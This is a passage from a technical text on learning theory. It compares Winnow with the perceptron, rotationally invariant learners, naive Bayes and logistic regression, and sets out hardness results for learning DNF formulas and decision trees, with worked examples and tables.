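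Suppose that there are eight attributes and the label is simply x1. The examples alternate between 01111111 and 11111111. The table shows the weights after each trial:

| Trial | Example | Label | Perceptron: x1 / each other / threshold | Winnow: x1 / each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01111111 | 0 | 0 / −1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 11111111 | 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| 3 | 01111111 | 0 | 1 / −1 / 1 | no mistake |
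| 4 | 11111111 | 1 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| 5 | 01111111 | 0 | 2 / −1 / 1 | no mistake |
| 6 | 11111111 | 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 | no mistake |

Winnow makes three mistakes and then none, while the perceptron makes a mistake in each of the first 17 trials. Every second mistake cancels the changes to the seven irrelevant weights, and the weight of x1 grows by only 1 each time. With 1,000 attributes, the perceptron makes 2,001 mistakes on the same kind of sequence and Winnow makes ten.

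Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, use sequences like this one to show that the perceptron can make 2k(n − k + 1) + 1 mistakes when the target is an OR of k attributes. Littlestone had proved that Winnow makes at most 2k log2 n + 2. His argument counts the two kinds of mistake separately:

1. Each time Winnow wrongly predicts 0, it doubles the weight of at least one relevant attribute. It never sets such a weight to 0, because the label is 1 whenever a relevant attribute is 1. It also never doubles a weight that has reached n/2. Each relevant weight can therefore double at most log2 n times, which allows at most k log2 n mistakes of this kind.
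2. The weights add up to n at the start. A doubling adds at most n/2 to the total, and each time Winnow wrongly predicts 1, it removes at least n/2. Since the total can't become negative, mistakes of this kind exceed the doublings by at most two.

With three relevant attributes, the limit is 61 mistakes for 1,000 attributes and 121 for a million. No algorithm can do much better, because Littlestone also shows that every learner makes at least roughly k log2(n/k) mistakes in the worst case. The same limits hold for conjunctions, which turn into ORs if we swap 0 and 1 in all attributes and labels. A limit on mistakes also leads to a PAC guarantee, since standard methods convert a learner with a mistake limit into a PAC learner.

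Adding irrelevant attributes raises the mistake limit much less with Winnow. For the ten-pair function, a learner could give Winnow all 801 terms with at most two literals as attributes. The target is then an OR of ten of them, so Winnow makes at most 194 mistakes. Using all 3^20 conjunctions would raise the limit only to 635, but the program would then have to update about 3.5 billion weights.

Winnow's advantage depends on having few relevant attributes. For m-of-n functions, Littlestone's mistake bound for the second version of Winnow grows with the product of the number of relevant attributes and the number that must be 1. For majority on 20 attributes, the bound is about 9,300 mistakes. A learner that lists all threshold functions and follows the vote of those not yet ruled out would make fewer than 340, since each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, but the list is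 far too long to store.

Both algorithms can make exponentially many mistakes on threshold functions that need very large weights. For the perceptron, this is because each mistake changes a weight by at most 1. Kivinen and colleagues point to methods based on linear programming that make at most about n² log n mistakes on any threshold function.

Kivinen and colleagues also tested the algorithms on random examples, since a worst-case sequence may not be typical. The target was an OR of k attributes, and about half the examples were labeled 1. With k = 20, increasing the total number of attributes from 200 to 400 hardly affected Winnow but caused the perceptron to make many more mistakes. This happened even though the researchers had tuned the perceptron's settings to each problem, using information a learner would not normally have.

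When half of the attributes were relevant, the perceptron made fewer mistakes than Winnow. Examples in those experiments averaged fewer than two attributes equal to 1, which also favors the perceptron. The two algorithms use the same language but have different preference biases. Winnow is biased toward units with a few large weights, which helps only if such a unit can represent the target.

### Learners that are indifferent to rotation

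A large family of algorithms shares the perceptron's difficulty with irrelevant attributes. Kivinen and colleagues call an algorithm additive if its weights are always the starting weights plus a sum of multiples of the examples. They prove that, for suitable n, every additive algorithm makes (n + k − 1)/2 or more mistakes on some sequence of examples whose target is an OR of at most k attributes. Choosing the multipliers better can reduce the perceptron's worst case to little more than n mistakes, but the number still grows linearly with n.

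Ng (2004) gave a more general argument in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. Each example is a point in n-dimensional space, and an algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training examples and the new case in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. The perceptron has this property when its weights start at 0, because its predictions depend only on the lengths of the examples and the angles between them. Support vector machines with the usual settings, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, also have it. Winnow and decision trees that test one attribute at a time do not.

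Ng proved that any rotationally invariant algorithm has some problem on which it needs examples in proportion to n/ε, even though a single attribute determines the label. The proof has three steps:

1. Threshold units on n attributes have a VC dimension of n + 1. For any algorithm, there is therefore a target unit and a distribution of cases for which it needs examples in proportion to n/ε.
2. Rotate the space so that the target's boundary is at a right angle to the first axis. The label now depends only on whether x1 exceeds some value.
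3. The algorithm makes the same predictions before and after the rotation, so it needs just as many examples for the rotated problem.

A learner that looks for one relevant attribute needs a number of examples that grows only with log n, where n is the number of attributes. A rotationally invariant learner can't favor targets that depend on one attribute, because a rotation can turn a target that depends on x1 alone into one that depends on a weighted sum of all the attributes, and the learner has to treat both the same way.

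Ng's main example is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability and usually penalizes large weights. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights (L2), the method is rotationally invariant, because a rotation does not change this sum. If it is the sum of their absolute values (L1), the method is not invariant, and Ng proved that the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of attributes. He compared the two penalties using 100 examples and up to 1,000 attributes, only one of which was relevant. As he added irrelevant attributes, the error quickly approached 50% with the L2 penalty but stayed low with the L1 penalty.

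The theorem describes a worst case, and its proof uses a hard problem with real-valued attributes. Whether rotational invariance is a disadvantage in practice depends on what the attributes mean. Kivinen and colleagues point out that attributes often measure different physical quantities in different units, so the original axes have a meaning that a rotation would destroy. If the attributes were arbitrary mixtures of the quantities that matter, there would be little reason to prefer using few of them.

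The argument also covers many neural networks, which pass the results of weighted sums through further layers of similar units. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (2020) gives two conditions: every unit in the first layer must receive all the inputs, and its weights must start at zero or at random values that favor no direction. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then preserves the invariance. Rotating the inputs rotates the first-layer weights with them, so every weighted sum stays the same.

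These results apply only when there are fewer examples than attributes. With n suitable examples and no errors in the labels, ordinary linear regression finds the one relevant attribute exactly. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) removed this limit for noisy labels in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*. In their problem, the label is the value of one attribute plus random noise. With 1,024 attributes, 100 times as many examples and noise of about the same size as the signal, any rotationally invariant method has an average squared error of at least 0.0099. A method with multiplicative updates, similar to Winnow's, has an error of at most 0.0010 with 95% probability.

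A small change to a network can have a similar effect. In a "spindly" network, each input weight is the product of two adjustable numbers, so gradient descent changes large weights faster than small ones. But giving up rotational invariance doesn't always help. Warmuth and colleagues found that Adagrad and Adam, two common training methods that adapt the step size for each weight, tend to fit the noise before the relevant attribute.

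The proof assumes that the inputs have no preferred direction, but most real data do. Warmuth and colleagues therefore also trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. An ordinary network and a spindly one both classified 85% of new pictures correctly. After the researchers added as many random pixels as real ones, the spindly network still reached 85%, but the ordinary one fell to 71%. The ordinary network gave the random pixels almost the same weight as the real ones.

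*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the lower bound from numerical labels to classification with logistic loss. Its experiments show the same gap when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, although that case is still unproven.

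## Naive Bayes

The perceptron and Winnow change their weights whenever they make a mistake. With Boolean attributes, naive Bayes also produces a weighted sum with a threshold, but it computes each weight from simple counts and never checks whether the sum classifies the training examples correctly. This makes it fast, and it often does well with few examples. However, it can fail to learn a function that a threshold unit can represent exactly, even with unlimited data.

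### From Bayes' rule to a product of counts

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label y for a case with attributes x1 to xn:

P(y | x1, ..., xn) = P(y) × P(x1, ..., xn | y) / P(x1, ..., xn)

The denominator is the same for both labels, so a learner only has to compare the numerators. P(y) is easy to estimate from the share of training examples with the label y. The second factor is much harder to estimate, because most combinations of values will never occur in the training data.

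Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the attributes are independent within each class. The numerator then becomes a product of single-attribute probabilities:

P(y) × P(x1 | y) × P(x2 | y) × ... × P(xn | y)

For 20 Boolean attributes, this takes only 41 estimates: one for the labels and two for each attribute. The learner calculates the product for each label and chooses the label with the larger one. The five bowls of oatmeal give these estimates:

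| Class | Share of bowls | Hot | Bright | Reeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty | 1/5 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| Not tasty | 4/5 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

For bowl 110, the product is 1/5 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0.2 for "tasty" and 4/5 × 1/4 × 2/4 × 3/4 = 0.075 for "not tasty", so naive Bayes predicts "tasty". For the untried bowl 111, the product for "tasty" is zero, because the only tasty bowl did not reek.

A single empty count can therefore cancel all the other evidence, so most programs add a small amount to every count. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, add 1/m when there are m training examples. With this correction, the products for bowl 111 are 0.021 for "tasty" and 0.030 for "not tasty", so the prediction is still "not tasty", but only narrowly.

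### A threshold unit whose weights come from separate counts

Suppose that an attribute is 1 with probability p in the positive class and q in the negative class. To compare the two products, take the logarithm of their ratio, the log-odds. The attribute adds log(p/q) to the log-odds if it is 1, and log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is 0. Changing it from 0 to 1 therefore raises the log-odds by

w = log[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

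This is the attribute's weight. The log-odds are then w1x1 + ... + wnxn + b, where the constant b combines the ratio of the class frequencies with the contributions the attributes make when they are all 0. The label is 1 when the sum is at least zero. Naive Bayes with Boolean attributes is therefore a linear threshold unit and has the same limits as any other.

Each weight depends only on how often its own attribute is 1 in each class. If the data contain the same attribute twice under different names, both copies get the full weight, so the evidence counts double. A learner that fits all its weights together could divide the weight between the copies.

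### The 3-of-7 function

The 3-of-7 function is 1 when at least three of seven attributes are 1. A threshold unit with weights of 1 and a threshold of 3 computes it exactly. Naive Bayes gets it wrong, an observation Domingos and Pazzani credit to Ron Kohavi's 1995 thesis.

Suppose that all 128 cases are equally likely and that the learner knows every probability exactly. The function is 1 in 99 cases and 0 in 29. Any given attribute is 1 in 57 of the positive cases and seven of the negative ones, so p = 57/99 = 19/33 and q = 7/29. By symmetry, all seven attributes have the same weight:

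w = ln[(19 × 22) / (7 × 14)] = 1.45

The constant b is −2.84, so the log-odds are 1.45s − 2.84, where s is the number of attributes that are 1. They become positive when s exceeds 1.96:

| Attributes equal to 1 | Cases | True label | Naive Bayes probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 19.9% |
| 2 | 21 | 0 | 51.5% |
| 3 | 35 | 1 | 81.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 95.1% |
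| 5 to 7 | 29 | 1 | over 98% |

Naive Bayes wrongly gives the label 1 to every case with exactly two 1s, so its error is 21/128, or 16.4%. The independence assumption causes these errors. If attributes in the positive class were independent and each was 1 with probability 19/33, 9.6% of positive cases would have exactly two 1s, but none do. The same calculation gives 31% for the negative class, but the true figure is 72%. Since positive cases are 3.4 times as common, the product for the label 1 is slightly larger.

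The 16.4% error comes entirely from the way naive Bayes chooses its weights and threshold. The language contains the target function, and more data can't reduce the error because the probabilities are already exact. So even when a language suits a target function perfectly, a particular learner that uses the language may never find that function.

Domingos and Pazzani give two larger examples and formulas for any m-of-n function. For 8-of-25, naive Bayes wrongly labels cases with six or seven 1s as 1. Its error is 2.0%, hardly better than the 2.2% from always answering 1. For 17-of-25, it wrongly labels cases with 17 or 18 1s as 0, and these make up 86% of the positive cases.

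In these examples the weights are equal, as they should be, and only the threshold is wrong. Domingos and Pazzani therefore added a constant to the log-odds and chose the value that gave the fewest mistakes on the training data. In preliminary tests with up to 17 attributes, the adjusted classifier made no mistakes on any m-of-n function when trained on all the cases. The adjustment also raised accuracy on a set of mushroom records from 93.9% to 96.2%.

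The next table compares naive Bayes with the best possible threshold unit. All cases are again equally likely, and the probabilities are exact.

| Function | Cases | Errors of the best unit | Errors of naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction x1x3, with four attributes | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of four | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjoint pairs x1x2 OR x3x4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Parity of four | 16 | 5 | 8 |
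| 3-of-7 | 128 | 0 | 21 |

Naive Bayes computes majority correctly with both four and 20 attributes. For disjoint pairs, it gives all four attributes the same weight and requires three to be 1, so it misses 1100 and 0011. With ten pairs, its error is 5.4%, compared with 5.6% for always answering 1. For parity, p and q are both one half for every attribute, so all the weights are zero and every case is a tie.

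### When wrong probabilities give the right label

Attributes are seldom independent within a class, yet naive Bayes often predicts well. Domingos and Pazzani's explanation is that a classifier only needs to rank the labels correctly. If the true probability of the label 1 is 51% and naive Bayes estimates 99%, the estimate is very poor, but naive Bayes still picks the more probable label.

They illustrate this with three attributes, A, B and C, where B is an exact copy of A and C is independent of A within each class. The two labels are equally common. If A alone implies an 80% probability of label 1 and C alone implies 50%, the correct combined probability is 80%. Naive Bayes counts A twice and gets 94%, but it still chooses the correct label. Its label differs from the correct one only when A and C favor opposite labels and are almost equally strong. For example, if A implies 40% and C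 implies 65%, the correct probability is 55% and naive Bayes gives 45%. The labels differ for 9.7% of all possible pairs of these two probabilities, weighted equally.

Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes chooses the best label in half of the space of possible true probabilities and products. This is weak evidence in its favor, because two products that had nothing to do with the data would achieve the same. Their result for conjunctions is more useful. If all cases are equally likely and the probabilities are exact, naive Bayes classifies every conjunction correctly:

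1. Take a conjunction of k literals and ignore any irrelevant attributes, whose weights are zero. Only one of the 2^k cases is positive, and all the literals are true in it, so p = 1 for each literal.
2. If a case makes any literal false, the product for the label 1 contains a factor of 0. The product for the label 0 is positive, so naive Bayes correctly chooses 0.
3. If all the literals are true, the product for the label 1 is 1/2^k. Each literal is true in fewer than half of the negative cases, so the product for the label 0 is less than (1/2)^k. Naive Bayes correctly chooses 1.

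The independence assumption is false here. For x1x2, x1 is 1 in a third of the negative cases, but in none of those where x2 is 1. A similar proof covers ORs of literals. *An Analysis of Data Characteristics that Affect Naive Bayes Performance* (Rish, Hellerstein and Thathachar, 2001) extends the result to attributes with more than two values, if exactly one case has a different label from all the others.

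When cases are not equally likely, naive Bayes can fail on a conjunction of three or more literals even if positive cases are common. This contradicts Domingos and Pazzani, who argue that it can fail only if positive cases are extremely rare. Suppose the target is x1x2x3, 20% of cases are 111, and the rest are split equally among 011, 101 and 110. Each attribute is 1 in two thirds of the negative cases. For 111, naive Bayes computes 0.2 for label 1 and 0.8 × (2/3)^3 = 0.237 for label 0, so it misses every positive case, whereas a simple threshold unit would make no mistakes.

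### Results on 28 data sets

Domingos and Pazzani compared naive Bayes with the tree learner C4.5, the rule learner CN2 and PEBLS, a program that classifies a new case by its similarity to stored examples. They used 28 data sets and 20 random divisions of each into training and test examples. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, at 79.1%, compared with 77.6% for PEBLS, 77.2% for C4.5 and 76.2% for CN2. It was more accurate than C4.5 on 19 data sets and less accurate on nine. The average hides large differences in both directions:

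| Data set | Naive Bayes | C4.5 | CN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA promoters | 87.9% | 74.3% | 75.9% |
| Labor negotiations | 91.3% | 78.1% | 82.1% |
| Primary tumor | 44.2% | 35.9% | 39.8% |
| Horse colic | 80.7% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| Congressional votes | 91.2% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Chess endgames | 88.0% | 99.2% | 98.1% |

Naive Bayes doesn't always do better when the attributes are closer to independent. Domingos and Pazzani measured the dependence between pairs of attributes within each class, and found that its average strength accounted for only 4% of the variation in the performance gap between naive Bayes and C4.5. In simulations by Rish and colleagues, naive Bayes did best when attributes were either completely independent or completely determined by one another, and worst in between.

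Correcting the strongest dependence is not always the best way to improve naive Bayes. Domingos and Pazzani constructed a function of six attributes that is 1 when at least two of A1, A5 and A6 are 1 and at least two of A2, A3 and A4 are 1. A1 and A2 were the most strongly dependent pair in their data. Ordinary naive Bayes classified 92.8% of new cases correctly, but replacing A1 and A2 with a single attribute that records both values reduced this to 90.1%. Choosing the pair by accuracy on held-out examples instead joined A5 and A6, the least dependent pair, and raised accuracy to 96.9%. In this problem, the dependence between attributes harmed accuracy less than the limits of a weighted sum did.

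### Winning with the wrong language

Domingos and Pazzani also compared naive Bayes with C4.5 on problems that suit C4.5. They generated random DNF formulas with 128 terms of about eight literals each, over 16, 32 or 64 attributes. They ran C4.5 with an extra step that converts its trees into rules, so its hypotheses were in the same language as the targets. With unlimited data, C4.5 would make no errors, while naive Bayes would still misclassify 30 to 35% of cases.

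Naive Bayes was nevertheless more accurate with up to about 1,000 examples, and its advantage lasted longer when there were more attributes. With very few examples, C4.5 was about as accurate as guessing, because its later splits rest on only a handful of them. Naive Bayes uses every example to estimate every weight, so its hypotheses depend much less on which examples are in the sample. On a small sample, this can matter more than its inability to express the target. Domingos and Pazzani cite Kohavi's similar finding on real data, where naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5 on data sets with hundreds to thousands of examples and less accurate on larger ones.

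### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Naive Bayes differs from C4.5 in both its language and its learning method. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) keeps the language fixed by comparing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Both produce a weighted sum, but logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to make the training labels as probable as possible. Naive Bayes is called generative because it models how the attributes are distributed in each class, while logistic regression is called discriminative because it models only how the label depends on the attributes.

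Ng and Jordan's argument has four steps:

1. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best threshold unit, so its error is no higher than that of naive Bayes. (Their proof treats a version that minimizes training mistakes directly.)
2. Logistic regression needs a number of examples in proportion to n to approach this limit, because the VC dimension of threshold units is n + 1.
3. Naive Bayes estimates 2n attribute probabilities separately. The chance that a given estimate is far off falls exponentially with the number of examples, so by the union bound a number in proportion to log n is enough to make all of them accurate at once.
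4. Small errors in these estimates rarely change the label if the log-odds are usually far from zero. This holds when a fixed share of the attributes differ between the classes and the dependence between attributes is not too strong. Naive Bayes then needs only about log n examples to approach its own limit.

As an example of the third step, suppose we want every estimate to be within 0.1 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. By a standard bound, 369 examples of each class are enough for 20 attributes, 565 for 1,000 and 910 for a million.

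The condition in the fourth step matters because, if only one of 1,000 attributes is relevant, small errors in the other 999 weights can add up and outweigh the relevant one. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty suits that kind of problem. Naive Bayes learns quickly when many attributes each carry some information.

If the argument is right, the two learning curves should often cross. Naive Bayes gets close to its final error early, and logistic regression, whose final error is lower, overtakes it later. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 data sets, with 1,000 random divisions of each, and mostly found this pattern. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, usually on small data sets where the training sample could not grow much.

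Bradley Efron's 1975 analysis had found a much smaller advantage for the generative approach. Efron assumed that the attributes in each class followed a bell-shaped distribution and let the generative method estimate the dependence between every pair of them, which requires a number of examples proportional to n. Naive Bayes can learn from so few examples because it assumes the attributes are independent, though this assumption also makes it wrong more often in the long run.

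### Later tests of the crossing curves

Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the 15 experiments. They found that the curves crossed on all eight data sets with continuous attributes but on only three of the seven with discrete ones, and concluded that the pattern is not reliable. Their comparison leaves out training sets with fewer examples than logistic regression has weights, where naive Bayes should have its largest lead.

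They also simulated data with two continuous attributes. The generative method did at least as well as logistic regression at every sample size when the data matched its assumptions. When the data strongly violated them, logistic regression was generally better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative method approached its limit faster. The simulations barely test the difference between log n and n, because n was only 2, but they confirm that a strong bias needs to be approximately right to be useful, even on small samples. The derivation of the weights above shows that naive Bayes always gives a linear function for attributes with the values 0 and 1, which Xue and Titterington doubted.

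Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the original proof of the difference between log n and n to the loss function that logistic regression uses in practice, and to more than two classes. They also compared the two methods on two standard sets of small images, using the outputs of seven pretrained image networks as attributes. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 comparisons, but it was more accurate on small samples in only about half of them. Its faster learning does not help if its final error is so high that logistic regression is better even on small samples.

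*Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison beyond weighted sums to generative and discriminative versions of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. In one set of text classification experiments, Kasa and colleagues trained networks of three sizes from scratch on nine benchmarks, with as few as 128 examples. With one layer, all versions were close to guessing on small samples, and only the discriminative one kept improving with more data. With 12 layers, the generative versions did better on small samples, and their lead shrank as the data grew. On large samples, however, the best 12-layer network was one that learned to fill in hidden words as well as the label, whereas Ng and Jordan's result for weighted sums would suggest that the purely discriminative one should do best.

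## When a short description exists but is hard to find

The bounds on the number of examples assume that the learner outputs a hypothesis that fits its data, but they don't include the time it takes to find one. For DNF formulas with three terms over 20 attributes, and ε = δ = 0.05, the finite bound gives 1,379 examples. But there are (3^20)^3 ways to choose the three terms, about 4 × 10^28, and a program that tried a billion of them per second would need more than a trillion years to try them all.

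Some languages allow a much faster search. To find a conjunction, a program can start with all 2n literals and delete every literal that is false in some positive example. This takes polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Whether DNF formulas with three terms can be learned in polynomial time depends on the language the learner may use for its hypothesis.

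### Three terms and three colours

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that a fast proper learner for these formulas could also decide whether a graph has a three-colouring. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and a three-colouring gives each node one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. This problem is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

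The proof turns a graph into training examples, with one attribute per node. Each node gives a positive example in which only its own attribute is 0. Each edge gives a negative example in which the attributes of both its ends are 0. A graph with five nodes and six edges gives these 11 examples:

| Node | Positive example | Edge | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01111 | 1–2 | 00111 |
| 2 | 10111 | 1–3 | 01011 |
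| 3 | 11011 | 2–3 | 10011 |
| 4 | 11101 | 2–5 | 10110 |
| 5 | 11110 | 3–4 | 11001 |
| | | 4–5 | 11100 |

One colouring makes nodes 1 and 4 red, node 2 green, and nodes 3 and 5 blue. Each colour gives a term, the AND of the attributes of all nodes that do not have that colour:

x2x3x5 OR x1x3x4x5 OR x1x2x4

This formula fits all 11 examples. The positive example for node 1 makes the red term x2x3x5 true, because that term leaves out x1. The two ends of an edge have different colours, so every term contains at least one of their attributes, and the negative example for that edge makes every term false.

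The reverse also works. Suppose that some DNF formula with three terms fits the examples, and give each node the colour of a term that is true of its positive example. If both ends of an edge, i and j, had the same colour, one term would be true of both their examples:

1. The value of xi is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, so the term can contain neither xi nor NOT xi. The same goes for xj.
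2. All other attributes are 1 in both examples and also in the negative example for the edge.
3. The term is therefore true of the negative example as well, and the formula doesn't fit.

To colour the graph, we can draw examples at random from these 11 and run the learner with ε = 1/12. A hypothesis that is wrong on any of them has an error of at least 1/11, so an acceptable hypothesis must fit them all. A polynomial-time proper learner would therefore find a three-colouring with high probability whenever one exists. This implies that no such learner exists unless NP = RP. The condition involves RP, a class of problems that fast randomized programs can solve, because the learner may make random choices.

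Pitt and Valiant prove the same for formulas with two terms. When the target has k ≥ 4 terms, even a learner allowed up to 2k − 3 terms can't succeed in polynomial time. Servedio reports a stronger result from 2008, that even when the target has two terms, a learner allowed any fixed number t of terms can't guarantee an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/t.

### The same functions as 3-CNF

A learner can avoid this obstacle by writing its hypothesis in CNF. Multiplying out a DNF formula with three terms gives an equivalent CNF formula in which each clause contains one literal from each term. Every such function therefore has a 3-CNF formula, one with at most three literals per clause. Pitt and Valiant credit the observation to Ravi Boppana. The search for a 3-CNF formula is simple:

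1. List all clauses with at most three literals. With 20 attributes there are 9,920.
2. Delete every clause that is false in some positive example.
3. Output the AND of the remaining clauses.

The hypothesis is true on every positive example, because step 2 removed every clause that was false on one. It is also false on every negative example, because at least one of the target function's clauses is false there, and the hypothesis contains all of those clauses. They are true on every positive example, so step 2 keeps them.

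On the graph above, the list contains 130 clauses, and the 50 with at least two attributes that are not negated survive. Their AND is true when at most one attribute is 0. This separates the positive examples from the negative ones but doesn't show how to colour the graph. The program can be fast because it doesn't solve the colouring problem. It would output the same formula for every graph with five nodes, including those that have no three-colouring.

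*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces the speed to the fact that the program only ever deletes, and never has to reconsider a choice. The price is a larger set of hypotheses and hence a larger bound on the number of examples. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) gives bounds for the two languages that grow in proportion to n and to n³. The next table compares them for 20 attributes, along with a second pair of languages:

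| Target function | Language of the hypothesis | Sufficient examples | Search for a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR of three terms | DNF with three terms | 1,379 | NP-hard |
| OR of three terms | 3-CNF | 137,581 | polynomial time |
| At least m of some attributes | Threshold unit with weights 0 and 1 | 398 | NP-hard |
| At least m of some attributes | Threshold unit with any weights | 4,774 | polynomial time |

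Pitt and Valiant proved the hardness result for weights of 0 and 1. Without that restriction, each example gives a linear inequality in the weights and the threshold, and linear programming can find values that satisfy all the inequalities.

The extra examples are necessary for 3-CNF targets, because the class itself needs a number of examples proportional to n³. For DNF targets with k terms, Servedio considers it conceivable that some learner could run in time polynomial in both n and k. No one has found one, and the n^(O(k)) method from Valiant's 1984 paper is still the fastest known for constant k. (The notation O(k) means at most a constant times k.) Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, studied a related problem, learning threshold units on cases with very few nonzero attributes, where there may be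 no unit that fits perfectly. About n/ε² examples are enough for a learner with unlimited time. A polynomial-time learner exists that uses about n²/ε², but under a common assumption about random logical formulas, none can succeed with only n/ε².

### Decision trees and their rank

The fastest known method for decision trees comes from *Learning decision trees from random examples* (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989). It depends on a measure called rank. A leaf has rank 0. Any other tree has the higher rank of the two subtrees below its first test, or one more than their rank if the two are equal.

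A tree for a conjunction has rank 1, because every test has a leaf on one side. The nine-leaf tree for x1x2 OR x3x4x5 has rank 2, because both branches below x1 have rank 1. The full tree for the parity of n attributes has rank n. A tree of rank r has at least 2^r leaves, so a tree with s leaves has rank at most log2 s.

Every tree of rank r has a subtree of rank at most r − 1 on at least one side of its first test. The search for a tree of rank r uses this fact:

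1. Try each attribute as the first test, and look for a tree of rank r − 1 that fits the examples on one side.
2. If there is one, look for a tree of rank r that fits the examples on the other side.
3. If that fails, stop. A tree of rank r that fitted all the examples would also fit the ones on that side, so no other first test can help.

With m examples, this takes time at most proportional to m(n + 1)^(2r). For trees with s leaves, the time is n^(O(log s)), which is polynomial if s is constant but not if s grows with n. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler also show that functions with both a short DNF and a short CNF can be learned in time n^(O((log n)²)).

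The method outputs a tree of low rank that may have many more leaves than the smallest one, so it again needs more examples. According to *On the Number of Examples and Stages Needed for Learning Decision Trees*, trees of rank 2 on 20 attributes have a VC dimension of 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, which gives a bound of 134,000 examples. A learner that searched only trees with nine leaves would need about 810.

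Finding a nearly smallest tree remains hard even if the learner can ask for the label of any case it chooses. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) first shows that constructing a tree at most a small fixed percentage larger than the smallest one is NP-hard. It then takes the parity of r independent copies of the function. This raises both the smallest size and the size a fast learner can reach to roughly the power r, so the ratio between them grows beyond any constant as r increases.

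### DNF formulas as polynomials

The fastest known method for learning DNF formulas with many terms doesn't output DNF either. Klivans and Servedio, in *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^(1/3))*, proved that any DNF formula with s terms over n variables can be written as a polynomial threshold function of degree O(n^(1/3) log s). A learner can therefore treat products of variables up to that degree as attributes and use linear programming to find a threshold function that fits the examples. The total time is 2^(Õ(n^(1/3) log s)), where Õ ignores logarithmic factors as well as constants.

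The obvious polynomial for a term with t literals is their product, which has degree t. Klivans and Servedio use a lower degree:

1. For each term, compute the share of its literals that are true. This is 1 if the term is true and at most 1 − 1/t if it is false.
2. Apply a Chebyshev polynomial, a standard tool for approximation, of degree about √t. After a slight rescaling, its value is at least 2 for a share of 1 and between −1 and 1 for every smaller share. For a term with 100 literals, degree 10 is enough.
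3. Raise the result to the power log2(2s), so that a true term contributes at least 2s. Add up the results for all terms. The sum is at most s if every term is false and at least s + 1 if any is true.

Terms with many literals need another step. Some attribute must occur in many of the long terms, so testing it makes a good share of them false for at least one of its values. Repeating this gives a decision tree of rank at most (2n/t) ln s + 1, where each leaf holds a DNF formula with at most t literals per term. The combined polynomial has degree roughly equal to the rank plus √t log s. If t is about n^(2/3), both parts of this sum are about n^(1/3) log s.

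Earlier methods by Bshouty and by Tarui and Tsukiji had an exponent of about √n. Klivans and Servedio's method can't be made much faster, because Minsky and Papert's DNF formula rules out a much lower degree. A substantially faster learner would have to use a different language.

### What changes when all cases are equally likely

All these running times hold for every distribution of cases. DNF is much easier to learn if the distribution is uniform, meaning that all cases are equally likely. A term with more than 17 literals is then true in fewer than one case in 260,000, so dropping every such term from a formula with 1,000 terms changes the label in at most 0.4% of cases. The learner can therefore consider only short terms, and there are far fewer of them.

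Verbeurgt (1990) used this in *Learning DNF Under the Uniform Distribution in Quasi-Polynomial Time* to learn DNF formulas with polynomially many terms in time n^(O(log(n/ε))), from a polynomial number of examples. The argument fails for arbitrary distributions, because a term with hundreds of literals may be true in half the cases.

The contrast is sharpest for formulas in which no attribute occurs more than once, such as disjoint pairs. With uniform data, a polynomial-time learner exists for all of them. With arbitrary distributions, they are as hard to learn as DNF in general. The reason is that we can give every occurrence of an attribute its own copy. The new formula uses each attribute once, and a distribution in which the copies always agree reproduces the old problem. (Disjoint pairs themselves are easy either way, since their terms have only two literals.)

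Letting the learner choose its examples also helps. Jeffrey Jackson proved in the 1990s that a learner that can ask for the label of any example can learn DNF in polynomial time under the uniform distribution. Without an assumption about the distribution, asking for labels is known to help only with some formulas. For DNFs with k terms, several algorithms take time polynomial in n and 2^k, and *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) gives the first improvement on that running time since 1992.

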